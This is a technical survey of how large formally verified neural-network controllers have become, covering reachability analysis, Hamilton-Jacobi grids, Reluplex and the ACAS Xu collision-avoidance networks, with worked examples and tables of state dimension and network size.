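# How large are the learned controllers that have been formally verified? State dimension and network size, 2015 to 2026

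## What is being counted: states, neurons and kinds of proof

A learned controller is a neural network, or another model fitted to data, that takes in measurements of a physical or software system and puts out commands to steer it, often many times a second. Formally verifying such a controller means computing a mathematical proof that the system behaves as required from every starting state in a given set, whereas testing covers only the starting states that somebody tried. A proof takes far more computation than testing, and the amount tends to climb steeply with the size of the problem. Researchers therefore measure progress by size, usually the number of variables that describe the system and the size of the network.

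Figures for the size of verified networks measure different achievements, depending on whether the network is examined by itself or together with the machine it steers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) say in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the best verifiers can handle more than a million neurons for some properties of a network examined by itself. In the latest round of an annual competition for tools that examine the network and machine together, no network had more than a thousand neurons and no machine had more than twelve variables (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

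### A pendulum and a network

The smallest problem in that competition already has all the parts. A ball sits on the end of a massless rod, and a motor applies a torque T to swing the rod towards upright. Control engineers call the system under control the plant. With mass and length both 0.5, no friction, and gravity set to 1, the plant obeys

θ̈ = 2 sin θ + 8T,

where θ is the angle from upright in radians and θ̈ its acceleration. The angle alone does not fix what happens next, since the rod may be swinging either way, so a full description needs the angle and its rate of change. The state dimension is the number of variables needed to describe the plant at one moment. Here it is two.

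Every 0.05 seconds the network reads the angle and the rate and outputs a torque, which the motor holds until the next reading. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) lists this network's shape as 2-25-25-1: two inputs, two hidden layers of 25 neurons each, and one output. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Network size means the number of hidden neurons, in this case 50. The parameters are all the weights and biases, which total 75 + 650 + 26 = 751.

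Plant and network together form the closed loop. If f is the plant's step and π the network, one turn of the loop takes the state x_k to

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, π(x_k)).

Each output feeds the next step. An open-loop analysis looks at π alone, as a map from inputs to outputs.

The pendulum starts with an angle between 1.0 and 1.175 and an angular rate between 0 and 0.2. From half a second until one second, the angle must lie between 0 and 1. To prove this, a tool tracks the reachable set, which contains every state the loop can be in at a given time from any of those starts. It does this for twenty steps of the loop and checks that every angle in the sets from half a second onward is within the required range.

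### Why the counts diverge

State dimension and network size don't rise together, even though the pendulum network's inputs are exactly the plant's states. The table gives five problems from the competition, with parameter counts calculated from the network shapes.

| Plant | State dimension | Network inputs | Hidden neurons | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 | 50 | 751 |
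| Cart with rotating weight (TORA) | 4 | 4 | 300 | 20,801 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 4 | 500 | 3,502 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 | 100 | 1,821 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 12 (assumed) | 192 | 9,347 |

The number of inputs to a network can differ from the number of states in the plant it controls. The cruise control plant has six states: position, speed and acceleration for each of two cars. Its network has five inputs, including two fixed settings (the desired speed and the desired time gap) and two differences between the cars. In another problem, a pole balanced on a cart, the plant has four states and the network has five inputs, because the angle enters as both a sine and a cosine. A controller that works from a camera may have thousands of inputs while its plant has only a handful of states, so counting inputs instead of states would make the control problem look much larger.

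A network with fewer neurons can have more parameters. The unicycle's network has 500 neurons in a single layer, while the network for the cart with the rotating weight has 300 neurons in three layers of 100 but six times as many parameters, because the number of weights between two neighbouring hidden layers is the product of their sizes. The number of hidden neurons is the better guide to difficulty. As Manino and colleagues note, the worst-case computation needed to verify a network depends on the number of nonlinear operations in it, and every hidden neuron normally adds one, while a weight only adds a term to a sum.

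The quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, is the case to keep in mind, since it has as many states as any plant in the competition. Its twelve states are three positions, three velocities, three angles and three rotation rates. The network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and three outputs, so its size is 192. If it takes all twelve states as input, the parameters are

A fully connected network with 12 inputs, three hidden layers of 64 neurons each and 3 outputs has (12 × 64 + 64) + 2 × (64 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 3 + 3) = 832 + 8,320 + 195 = 9,347 weights and biases.

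Only six of the twelve states vary at the start. The positions and velocities each range from −0.4 to 0.4, and the angles and rotation rates are exactly zero. The problem still has more than six dimensions, because the network reacts differently to different starts and the angles soon vary too. When a computed set is too loose, a standard remedy is to split the initial set into pieces and analyze each one separately. This is much less work with six varying states, because halving each range gives 64 pieces instead of the 4,096 that twelve would give.

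### Kinds of guarantee, from weak to strong

The weakest guarantee concerns the network alone: if the input lies in this set, the output lies in that set. By itself, it does not establish where a plant will go. A typical example is robustness, which means that no small change to an image alters the label a classifier gives it. Even this kind of guarantee is hard to check in the worst case, since the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks and sets with flat faces. The million-neuron figure comes only from guarantees of this kind.

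A finite-horizon guarantee covers the closed loop for a stated number of steps or seconds, but not beyond that. Trapiello and colleagues define the usual version, called reach-avoid. The tool must show that the reachable set X(t) lies inside a goal set G at the final step N and does not intersect A(t), the set of states to avoid, at any earlier step. The pendulum and quadrotor problems both belong to this category.

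No general algorithm can decide whether a closed loop stays safe for all time, as opposed to until a fixed deadline. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, by Schilling and Zimmermann, proves that it is undecidable whether a closed loop ever reaches a given set of states, even when the plant only returns the network's output as the next state. The proof uses networks with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers to simulate a two-counter machine, a very simple computer for which no algorithm can always tell whether it will halt. Safety can still be proved for particular loops. The usual approach is to look for a certificate, a function that implies the property if it satisfies certain inequalities. A barrier function, for example, marks out a set that contains every initial state and no unsafe state, and that the loop never leaves. If a search finds no certificate,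 the loop may be either safe or unsafe.

Stability on a region is stronger again, because the state must settle at a chosen rest point as well as stay out of trouble. The standard certificate is a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the rest point and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every turn of the loop:

V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x other than the rest point.

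*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how a network verifier can check this inequality over a box of states. The verifier computes a guaranteed linear bound on the difference between the two sides, and where the bound is inconclusive it splits the box and tries again. The difference is zero at the rest point, so the verifier has to allow a small tolerance there. A state inside the box may also leave it, so the certified region is normally a set of the form V ≤ c that fits inside the box and may be much smaller.

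The ranking is a convention and is not strict. A stability proof guarantees that trajectories starting in the certified region never reach unsafe states outside it, but unlike a reach-avoid proof, it sets no deadline for reaching the target.

A statistical guarantee does not belong in this order. Suppose engineers draw 6,905 starting states at random, simulate each one and see no failure. They can then state with 99.9 per cent confidence that fewer than one start in a thousand fails, because 0.999 to the power 6,905 is just under 0.001. This calculation does not depend on the dimension of the plant, so sampling can be used on systems far too large for proof, and some work on learned value functions relies on it. But the guarantee allows some states to fail and holds only for the distribution that was sampled, so a statistical result for a 40-dimensional system does not outrank a proof for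 a 12-dimensional one.

### Soundness and over-approximation

A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. A sound method may still fail to prove true properties, and in practice every tool does. The *Manual* for CORA, a widely used reachability toolbox, explains that exact reachable sets cannot be computed for most classes of system (Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues). Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the true one, usually with some excess. If this larger set avoids the unsafe states, so does the true set, but if it touches them, the result is inconclusive because the contact may lie entirely in the excess. Competition results therefore come in three kinds: verified, falsified (the tool has found a run that breaks the requirement) and unknown.

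The excess comes largely from ignoring how quantities depend on each other. If a number s is known only to lie between −1 and 1, then s − s is still zero, but a tool that bounds the two terms separately gets the range from −2 to 2. The same happens in a closed loop, where the command depends on the state. The torque applied to a pendulum depends on how far it leans, so a tool that bounds lean and torque separately must allow for pairs that never occur together. Trapiello and colleagues point out that this is why verifiers can be accurate on a network in isolation and still give coarse results when chained around a loop. The excess from each step carries into the next, which explains much of the gap between a million neurons and a thousand.

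### What a sound proof leaves out

Every proof of this kind concerns a model of the plant. The pendulum above, for example, has massless rods and a gravity of 1. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), for a safety result to carry over to a real machine, the model's reachable sets must contain the machine's, and engineers can check this only on finitely many measurements. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) widen a model until it encloses the recorded behaviour and attach a statistical guarantee to the enclosure. They tried this on a car's brake system. With this method, even a perfect proof about the model supports only a statistical claim about the hardware.

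The choice of time step can also change the result. Many analyses replace continuous motion with steps of fixed length, most simply by the Euler rule, which adds the rate of change times the step to the old state. When Trapiello and colleagues applied this rule to the cart with the rotating weight, using one-second steps, the loop was unstable and broke its safety limits within three seconds. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the same network on the same plant was stable, and their method verified it. The cart moves on a spring without friction. For a simple oscillator of that kind, the Euler rule multiplies the amplitude by √(1 + h²) at each step of length h, which is 41 per cent growth per step at h = 1 and almost none at h = 0.01.

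The timing of the controller can matter as much. In the 2026 competition, three tools verified the pendulum with the torque held constant for 0.05 seconds at a time. The fourth, immrax, assumes that the network updates the torque continuously, and Sasaki and colleagues show a simulated run under that assumption that misses the target.

Proofs usually concern exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited digits and introduce rounding errors. Althoff and Grebenyuk state in *Implementation of Interval Arithmetic in CORA 2016* that their toolbox neglects these errors, which are difficult to bound for functions such as the sine. Rounding also affects the network when it runs. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and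 every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

Those networks were designed to deceive, but software can also err without them. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) documents an error in Flow\*, the library that one of the 2026 competitors uses for its plants. For the equation x′ = x², Flow\* returned "SAFE" for a limit that an exact solution exceeds by about 5 × 10⁻⁸. An error that small matters only where the safety margin is equally thin, but the result is still unsound, and Flow\* was built to be sound. *Linear Axiomatization of Linear Differential Equations* (2026) observes that few reachability algorithms have themselves been formally verified.

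### How to report a record

A record needs six entries: state dimension, network size, initial set, horizon, plant type and kind of guarantee. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) is a partial precedent, since its results table lists the dimension, the number of hidden layers and the neurons per layer for each problem.

Plant type is either linear or nonlinear. In a linear plant, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command. Tools can compute exactly how such a step transforms a zonotope, a many-sided generalisation of a box, but even a quadratic step requires an over-approximation. High dimensions therefore take much less computation in linear plants, and a 50-state linear record may have been easier to achieve than a 12-state nonlinear one.

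The entry should include the initial set because shrinking it can make almost any proof succeed. A full entry for the competition's quadrotor problem would list 12 states, a nonlinear plant, 192 hidden neurons, an initial set in which six states vary within ±0.4, and a finite-horizon guarantee over five seconds. One 2026 tool failed on this problem and succeeded only when the range of each of those six states was a hundredth as wide, which reduces the volume of the initial set to a trillionth.

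## Reachability on grids since 2015: the limit near six states

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can provide a safety guarantee for a learned controller without any analysis of its network. Engineers compute in advance the set of states from which some command can still keep the plant safe. While the plant runs, a supervising program lets the network control it inside that set and takes over at the edge. The network can be any size because the computation involves only the plant, but the method becomes impractical at about six state dimensions.

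### The value function

The computation starts from a set of states to avoid, which researchers call the failure set or, confusingly, the target set. Let l(x) be the signed distance from state x to that set, negative inside it.

Suppose a car is heading for a wall. The plant has two states, the distance p to the wall and the closing speed v. The failure set is p < 0, so l is p. The brakes can slow the car by up to 5 m/s², but a slope or a gust of wind (the disturbance) may push it forward by up to 1 m/s². At 10 m/s, the car needs 10 metres to stop without the disturbance and 12.5 metres if the disturbance stays at its maximum. At that speed and 11 metres from the wall, the car may therefore hit the wall even under full braking, although l is still 11.

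The value function V(x, t) accounts for this. It is the smallest value that l reaches over the next t seconds if the commands are the best possible and the disturbance is the worst possible. A state is safe for t seconds if V is not negative. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a game in which the disturbance may depend on the current command but not on future ones. Real wind does not respond to commands, but the assumption ensures that the guarantee covers the worst wind that could occur. For the car, once t is long enough for it to stop, V = p − v²/8. At 11 metres and 10 m/s, this is −1.5.

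Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the condition that V satisfies, a variational inequality:

min{ −∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, 0) = l(x).

With a disturbance included, as in Weekly and Bayen (2026), *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, the term H is

H = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

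Here u is the command, d the disturbance, f the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V the slope of V along each axis. H is the rate at which V changes along the plant's motion under the best command and the worst disturbance.

At every state, neither term in the braces is negative and at least one is zero. If l − V is zero, the plant will never be closer to failure than it is now. If the other term is zero, a longer horizon changes V at the rate H. For the braking car, V has slope 1 in p and −v/4 in v, while p falls at rate v and v falls at rate 4. So H = −v + v = 0, and a longer horizon makes no difference once the car has had time to stop. Once V stops changing with t at every state, the guarantee has no time limit. The safe set is then also the largest possible, because no command can rule out failure from a state outside it.

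### Solving it on a grid

Few plants have a formula for V as simple as the car's, so a solver stores V as a table with one number for each point of a grid over the state space, and proceeds as follows.

1. It sets V equal to l at every grid point.
2. It estimates the slopes of V at each point from the values at neighbouring points.
3. It finds the best command and the worst disturbance there. If both enter f linearly, each takes one of its extreme values, and the signs of the slopes determine which.
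4. It advances V by a short time step, with some artificial smoothing to keep the calculation stable.
5. It keeps the smaller of the old and new values, so that a state once unsafe stays unsafe, and returns to step 2 until the horizon is over or V has stopped changing.

Halving the grid spacing in a six-state problem multiplies the number of grid points by 64. The time step has to shrink with the spacing, so the total computation grows by a factor of about 128.

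The result is an approximation. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that an exact answer would need an infinitely fine grid. The error can also make the computed unsafe set too small, which is dangerous. Weekly and Bayen compared their solver with hj_reachability, a Python package from Stanford. On a four-state chase between two vehicles, their unsafe set was 7.1 to 7.5 per cent smaller. The programs differed in their smoothing and their treatment of the grid's edge. Once Weekly and Bayen matched both choices, the sets agreed to within 0.6 per cent. Neither program is wrong, but neither produces a strict over-approximation. A grid solution becomes a sound proof only with a margin that provably covers the numerical error.

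### Overriding a learned controller

In the finished table, the value V at the current state shows how near the edge of the safe set is. The table also determines the safe command, which attains the maximum in H and steers away from that edge. The supervising program, or safety filter, passes the network's command through while V is above a small threshold and otherwise substitutes the safe command. In the six-entry record, the initial set is the whole safe set, the horizon can be unlimited, and network size doesn't matter.

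Akametalu, Fisac and co-authors introduced this scheme for controllers that are still learning in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2014) and *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019). According to Bansal and colleagues, the supervisor works with any learning algorithm. It intervenes when the plant reaches the edge of the safe set or when new measurements reduce confidence in the model used to compute that set. In the experiments, a quadrotor ran policy-gradient reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, without crashing, and it retreated safely when the experimenters introduced a strong external disturbance. The guarantee was partly probabilistic because the supervisor refined its safety analysis from flight data. The analysis also treated the quadrotor as a point mass.

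When the override takes over only at the boundary, a learned controller that keeps heading there triggers it repeatedly, and Wang and colleagues warn that the motion can become erratic.

### The storage calculation

A grid with M points per axis needs Mⁿ values for a plant with n states. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, calculates that six states need more than 10¹² values at 101 points per axis. The table extends this calculation to other dimensions and a coarser grid, assuming eight bytes per value.

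| States | Values, 101 per axis | Storage | Values, 25 per axis | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,201 | 82 kB | 625 | 5 kB |
| 4 | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 0.8 GB | 3.9 × 10⁵ | 3 MB |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 84 GB | 9.8 × 10⁶ | 78 MB |
| 6 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 8.5 TB | 2.4 × 10⁸ | 2 GB |
| 7 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 860 TB | 6.1 × 10⁹ | 49 GB |
| 12 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10¹² TB | 6.0 × 10¹⁶ | 480,000 TB |

Each additional state multiplies storage by 101, which is about 6.7 doublings. If affordable memory doubled every two years, adding one state at the same resolution would take about thirteen years. The twelve-state quadrotor from the competition is too large for any grid fine enough to be useful.

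Coarser grids make the growth slower but still exponential. At 25 points per axis, a seventh state costs 4.6 doublings instead of 6.7.

### The stated limit and the largest grids

Researchers' estimates suggest that the limit has moved by about one state in eleven years. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, wrote that problems become intractable at approximately five dimensions. Rubies-Royo, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability*, counted any dimension above five as "high". In November 2026, Wang and colleagues put the practical range at six states or fewer.

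Much of that gain came from better use of memory. Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022) observed in *OptimizedDP* that the standard MATLAB toolbox stored every intermediate quantity, such as each slope, in its own array as large as the grid. Their solver computes each new value in a single pass without those arrays and divides the grid points among the processor's threads. On a 16-thread desktop processor, it solved a six-state model of an underwater vehicle in waves, with 25 points per axis, in 24 hours. The MATLAB toolbox could not run that case. Bui and colleagues regard six states as the practical limit for a personal computer with 32 GB of memory. A seventh state at the same resolution would typically exceed that memory, because one copy of the grid values would take 24 GB even at four bytes per value, and a solver typically holds an old and a new copy.

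The largest system that anyone has solved on a full grid appears to have seven states. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues computed the unsafe set for a robot car driving near a human-driven one in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2020). They used BEACLS, a C++ solver, and believed theirs was the first attempt at a relative model with seven states.

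| Computation | States | Points per axis | Total points | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2018 | 4 | 121 | 214 million | 3 days |
| Leung and colleagues, 2020 | 7 | 13 on two axes, 9 on five | 10 million | about 70 hours |
| Bui and colleagues, 2022 | 6 | 25 | 244 million | 24 hours |
| Weekly and Bayen, 2026 | 4 | 51 | 6.8 million | 0.22 seconds |

The seven-state run has the most states but only a twenty-fourth as many points as the six-state one. Its two axes for relative position cover 30 metres along the road and 10 metres across it with 13 points each, so neighbouring points are 2.5 metres apart along the road, and the solver's users interpolate between them. Wang and colleagues used a grid of 159 million points for a five-state car on a race track, with 122 and 82 points on the two position axes but only 13 for speed and 17 for turn rate. The four-, five-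 and six-state grids all have roughly 200 million points, so the state count mostly reflects how coarse a grid the researchers were willing to accept. At 101 points per axis, 200 million points are enough for only four states.

The run times are harder to compare because the plants and horizons differ. Bui and colleagues solved a five-state problem with 102 million grid points in seven seconds. Their six-state problem had 2.4 times as many points and took about 12,000 times as long.

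A grid that is too coarse can invalidate the guarantee. In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their planner with one that relies on a precomputed grid. For a six-state vehicle, the grid took more than 115 hours to compute and 2.4 GB to store, and the controller that used it crashed because the grid was too coarse.

Leaving states out to save memory can do the same. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018) reports that in tests of the seven-state car model, V fell below zero in every experiment and simulation, even with the optimal avoidance controller. If the model had been accurate, a car that started in the safe set would have stayed there. But the model omitted relevant parts of the robot car's dynamics. It also let the human's car change the curvature of its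 path instantly, partly to keep the number of states manageable. The paper's simplest remedy is to add states for both cars. With one more state for each car and nine grid points along each new axis, the 2020 computation would take about eight months instead of 70 hours.

Graphics processors have so far made grid-based reachability faster without adding state dimensions. Weekly and Bayen solve their four-state problem with 51 points per axis in 0.22 seconds on a workstation card, where hj_reachability needs 3.9 seconds. That is a 17.5-fold speedup, but a fifth state at the same resolution would multiply the number of grid points by 51. As they write, "we only move the constants". The speed is still valuable because a solver that finishes within a control cycle can recompute the safe set when the wind or the road surface changes, whereas a precomputed table relies on earlier conditions. With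 31 points per axis, the same problem takes 16 milliseconds, fast enough to repeat 61 times a second. Weekly and Bayen put the limit for such use at four states and leave testing the recomputed set as a safety override to future work.

Replacing the table with a neural network trained to satisfy the same equation also avoids the storage problem, but the result is harder to certify.

### Splitting the plant

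Some plants with more states can be solved exactly on small grids because they separate into parts. Chen and Tomlin began with plants whose parts each have their own states, commands and disturbances. In their example, the motion of two quadrotors along x is independent of their motion along y, and they collide only if they overlap in both directions at once. The method solves one small problem per direction. It takes the larger of the two values at each moment, and then the smallest of these results over time. It has to combine the directions first, because two quadrotors that overlap in x now and in y a second later do not collide.

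*Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (Chen, Herbert and Tomlin, 2016) extended this to subsystems that share states. For a simple car at constant speed, the heading affects both the x and the y position, but neither position affects the other or the heading, so the car splits into two overlapping subsystems, (x, heading) and (y, heading). With 251 points per axis, the full three-state computation took about 80 minutes and the split one about 30 seconds, and the resulting sets were indistinguishable.

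The split is exact. A state is doomed if every possible series of commands ends with the car inside a rectangular obstacle, where x is in one range and y is in another. Every series meets both conditions exactly when every series meets the first and every series meets the second. The solver can therefore check the two conditions separately, even though the same steering affects both.

Chen and colleagues' main example is a quadrotor doing acrobatics in a vertical plane. Its six states are horizontal position and velocity, vertical position and velocity, and angle and rotation rate. Earlier researchers had broken its backflip into a series of smaller models because computing a six-state set was infeasible. The horizontal and vertical motions each depend on the angle and rotation rate but not on each other, so the plant splits into two four-state subsystems. At 101 points per axis, the split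 would reduce storage from 8.5 TB to 1.7 GB.

Decomposition requires each subsystem to evolve independently of the states it lacks. Many vehicle models meet this requirement because their position coordinates interact only through heading or tilt. The failure set must also split into separate conditions on the subsystems, as a box-shaped obstacle does. The 2016 theorem covers only whether the plant is inside the obstacle at one fixed moment, without disturbances. The argument fails for a collision at any time within a period, because the two conditions could each hold at different moments, while a collision requires both at once.

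Later work relaxed some of these conditions. By 2017, Bansal and colleagues had reported a decomposed computation for a ten-state model of a quadrotor near hover. For plants that do not split cleanly, they describe methods that treat some states as disturbances, which keeps the guarantee but makes the safe set smaller than necessary. A ten-state result of this kind depends on the structure of the particular plant and does not mean that anyone has solved a ten-state grid.

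Decomposition also requires the command to be a free choice. It works for an override, where the analysis checks whether any safe command exists. When a particular network reads all the states and sets the commands, every command depends on every state, so the subsystems are no longer independent.

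## The first proofs about neural controllers, 2017 to 2019

A safety override can work without any analysis of the network, but a proof about the network's own decisions has to account for its neurons. Before 2017, dedicated tools could do this only for networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) raised the figure to 300 neurons, on a set of networks that steer aircraft away from each other. Those proofs covered only the networks, but general tools for verifying the closed loop of network and plant followed within two years, on plants with at most six states.

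### The aircraft networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second it issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a left or right turn that is either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). The original design looks up advisories in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained neural networks to approximate the table.

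There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and five outputs, which score the five advisories, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. Each network has 13,305 parameters, and all 45 together take up less than 3 MB.

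### From a network to linear constraints

A very small network shows how the method works. It has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + b.

The output is the absolute value of x. Suppose someone wants to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. The solver searches for a counterexample, so it adds the constraint y > 1 and tries to satisfy all the constraints at once. Everything is linear except the two ReLUs, and each of those is linear once its state is known. An active neuron has a non-negative input and passes it on unchanged. An inactive neuron has an input of zero or less and puts out zero. That leaves four cases:

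- If both neurons are active, x must be 0, so y = 0.
- If only the first is active, x ≥ 0 and y = x.
- If only the second is active, x ≤ 0 and y = −x.
- If neither is active, x must again be 0, so y = 0.

Since y is at most 1 in every case, the property holds. Bounding each neuron separately would not have proved it, because a and b can each reach 1, which only bounds their sum by 2.

Linear programming can check each case quickly, but n neurons have 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. The difficulty is in avoiding having to check most of them.

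Two kinds of general-purpose solver accept such problems. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for linear arithmetic, and it can take each ReLU as an if-then-else statement. A mixed-integer solver needs a variable z that is either 0 or 1, and a constant M at least as large as any value the neuron's input v can take, positive or negative. The neuron's output w then satisfies

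w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, w ≤ v + M(1 − z), w ≤ Mz.

Setting z to 1 forces w = v, and setting it to 0 forces w = 0. Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that a suitable M is guaranteed to exist only if every network input has a bounded range. The solver first lets z take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear program, and fixes z at 0 or 1 only where necessary.

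Katz and colleagues tested existing solvers on eight simple verification problems for two of the aircraft networks, with a four-hour limit per problem. Among the SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSAT solved two each. The mixed-integer solver Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

The main idea of Reluplex is to postpone the case splits. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs that repairs a candidate solution one variable at a time. Reluplex treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables and allows their values to be temporarily inconsistent. It repairs an inconsistency by adjusting one of the two values, and it splits a neuron into an active and an inactive case only after repairing it five times. Each split also tightens the bounds on other neurons, which often determines whether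 they are active. In many runs, splitting on about a tenth of the neurons determined the states of all the others.

### The ten properties

The table gives total run times in hours, added up over all the networks on which a property was decided.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
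| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 false | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Slower intruder straight ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 |
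| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | false | 11 |
| 9. Intruder near, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Katz and colleagues judged the failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The failure of property 8 was a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table, and they planned to retrain the network.

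Run time depends heavily on the size of the input set that the proof covers. In a separate test, Reluplex checked whether the advisory stays the same when every input shifts by up to a given amount. For one input point, this took 6 seconds for shifts of up to 0.01 and about four hours for shifts of up to 0.1.

Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could invalidate these proofs. It measures the accumulated error and restarts from the original equations when the error passes a threshold, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

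The networks are still a standard test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 186 network-property pairs from them and allows 116 seconds for each, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days.

### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete: given a ReLU network and linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, does any input satisfy them all? The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses with three terms each, and every clause needs at least one true term. If p, q and r are each 0 or 1, then

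1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Adding up this expression over n clauses gives n exactly when the whole formula is true. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula, and hence on every problem in the large class NP. Network inputs are real numbers and not just 0 or 1, so the construction needs extra neurons to push them towards those values. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in that step, and also in the argument that the problem belongs to NP at all. They repaired both, and the result stands.

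Therefore, unless P equals NP, no algorithm can settle every network and property in time polynomial in their size. Restricting the shape of the network does not help much. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer and one output. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), the problem stays NP-complete for a single input between 0 and 1 if the network has many layers of only four neurons each, so a controller with few inputs can still be hard to verify.

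But NP-completeness concerns the worst case over all networks, so a particular trained network need not be hard to verify. Checking Property 4 took about five minutes per network, despite the 2³⁰⁰ possible cases.

A claimed error is also easier to check than a claim that none exists. A counterexample is a single input, which anyone can check by running the network. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that showing that no counterexample exists is coNP-complete. Nobody knows a way to make every such proof short.

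### From correct advisories to safe flights

Property 3 shows how little an open-loop proof can establish about a flight. It covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with the two aircraft flying in nearly opposite directions at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. For this system, a near mid-air collision usually means a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation. The aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally in less than 0.7 seconds, and a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 12 feet sideways in that time. If they are at the same altitude, no advice from the network can prevent the near-collision, even though property 3 holds.

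Julian and Kochenderfer, who had both worked on Reluplex, call such properties "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). They present a closed-loop method.

1. Divide the state space into cells, and use a network verifier to list every advisory that the network might give somewhere in each cell.
2. Mark all cells in which an encounter can begin.
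3. For each marked cell and each possible advisory, bound where the aircraft can be one second later, and mark every cell that overlaps this region.
4. Repeat until a collision cell is marked, in which case there is no proof, or until the marked set stops changing, in which case the loop is safe for all time.

They applied the method to two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. One of them, VerticalCAS, advises climbs and descents using nine networks with 125 hidden neurons each. The network analysis used 653,600 cells and took 5.5 CPU-hours. The method proved that no near-collision could occur with an intruder in level flight, even when the pilot's acceleration differed from the nominal value by up to 5 feet per second squared. The proof failed for a pilot who responded three seconds late, because the networks kept reversing their advice, but it succeeded again after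 a rule against repeated reversals was added.

HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, was harder to verify. Its 40 networks are no larger, but the analysis needed 74 million cells and 227 CPU-hours, even with both speeds fixed. Letting both speeds vary, with only ten cells for each, would multiply the number of cells by 100. The proof assumed that the intruder flew straight and that the pilot followed every turn rate exactly, and it failed under slightly looser assumptions. With networks retrained to alert more readily, the proof held for deviations of 0.2 degrees per second.

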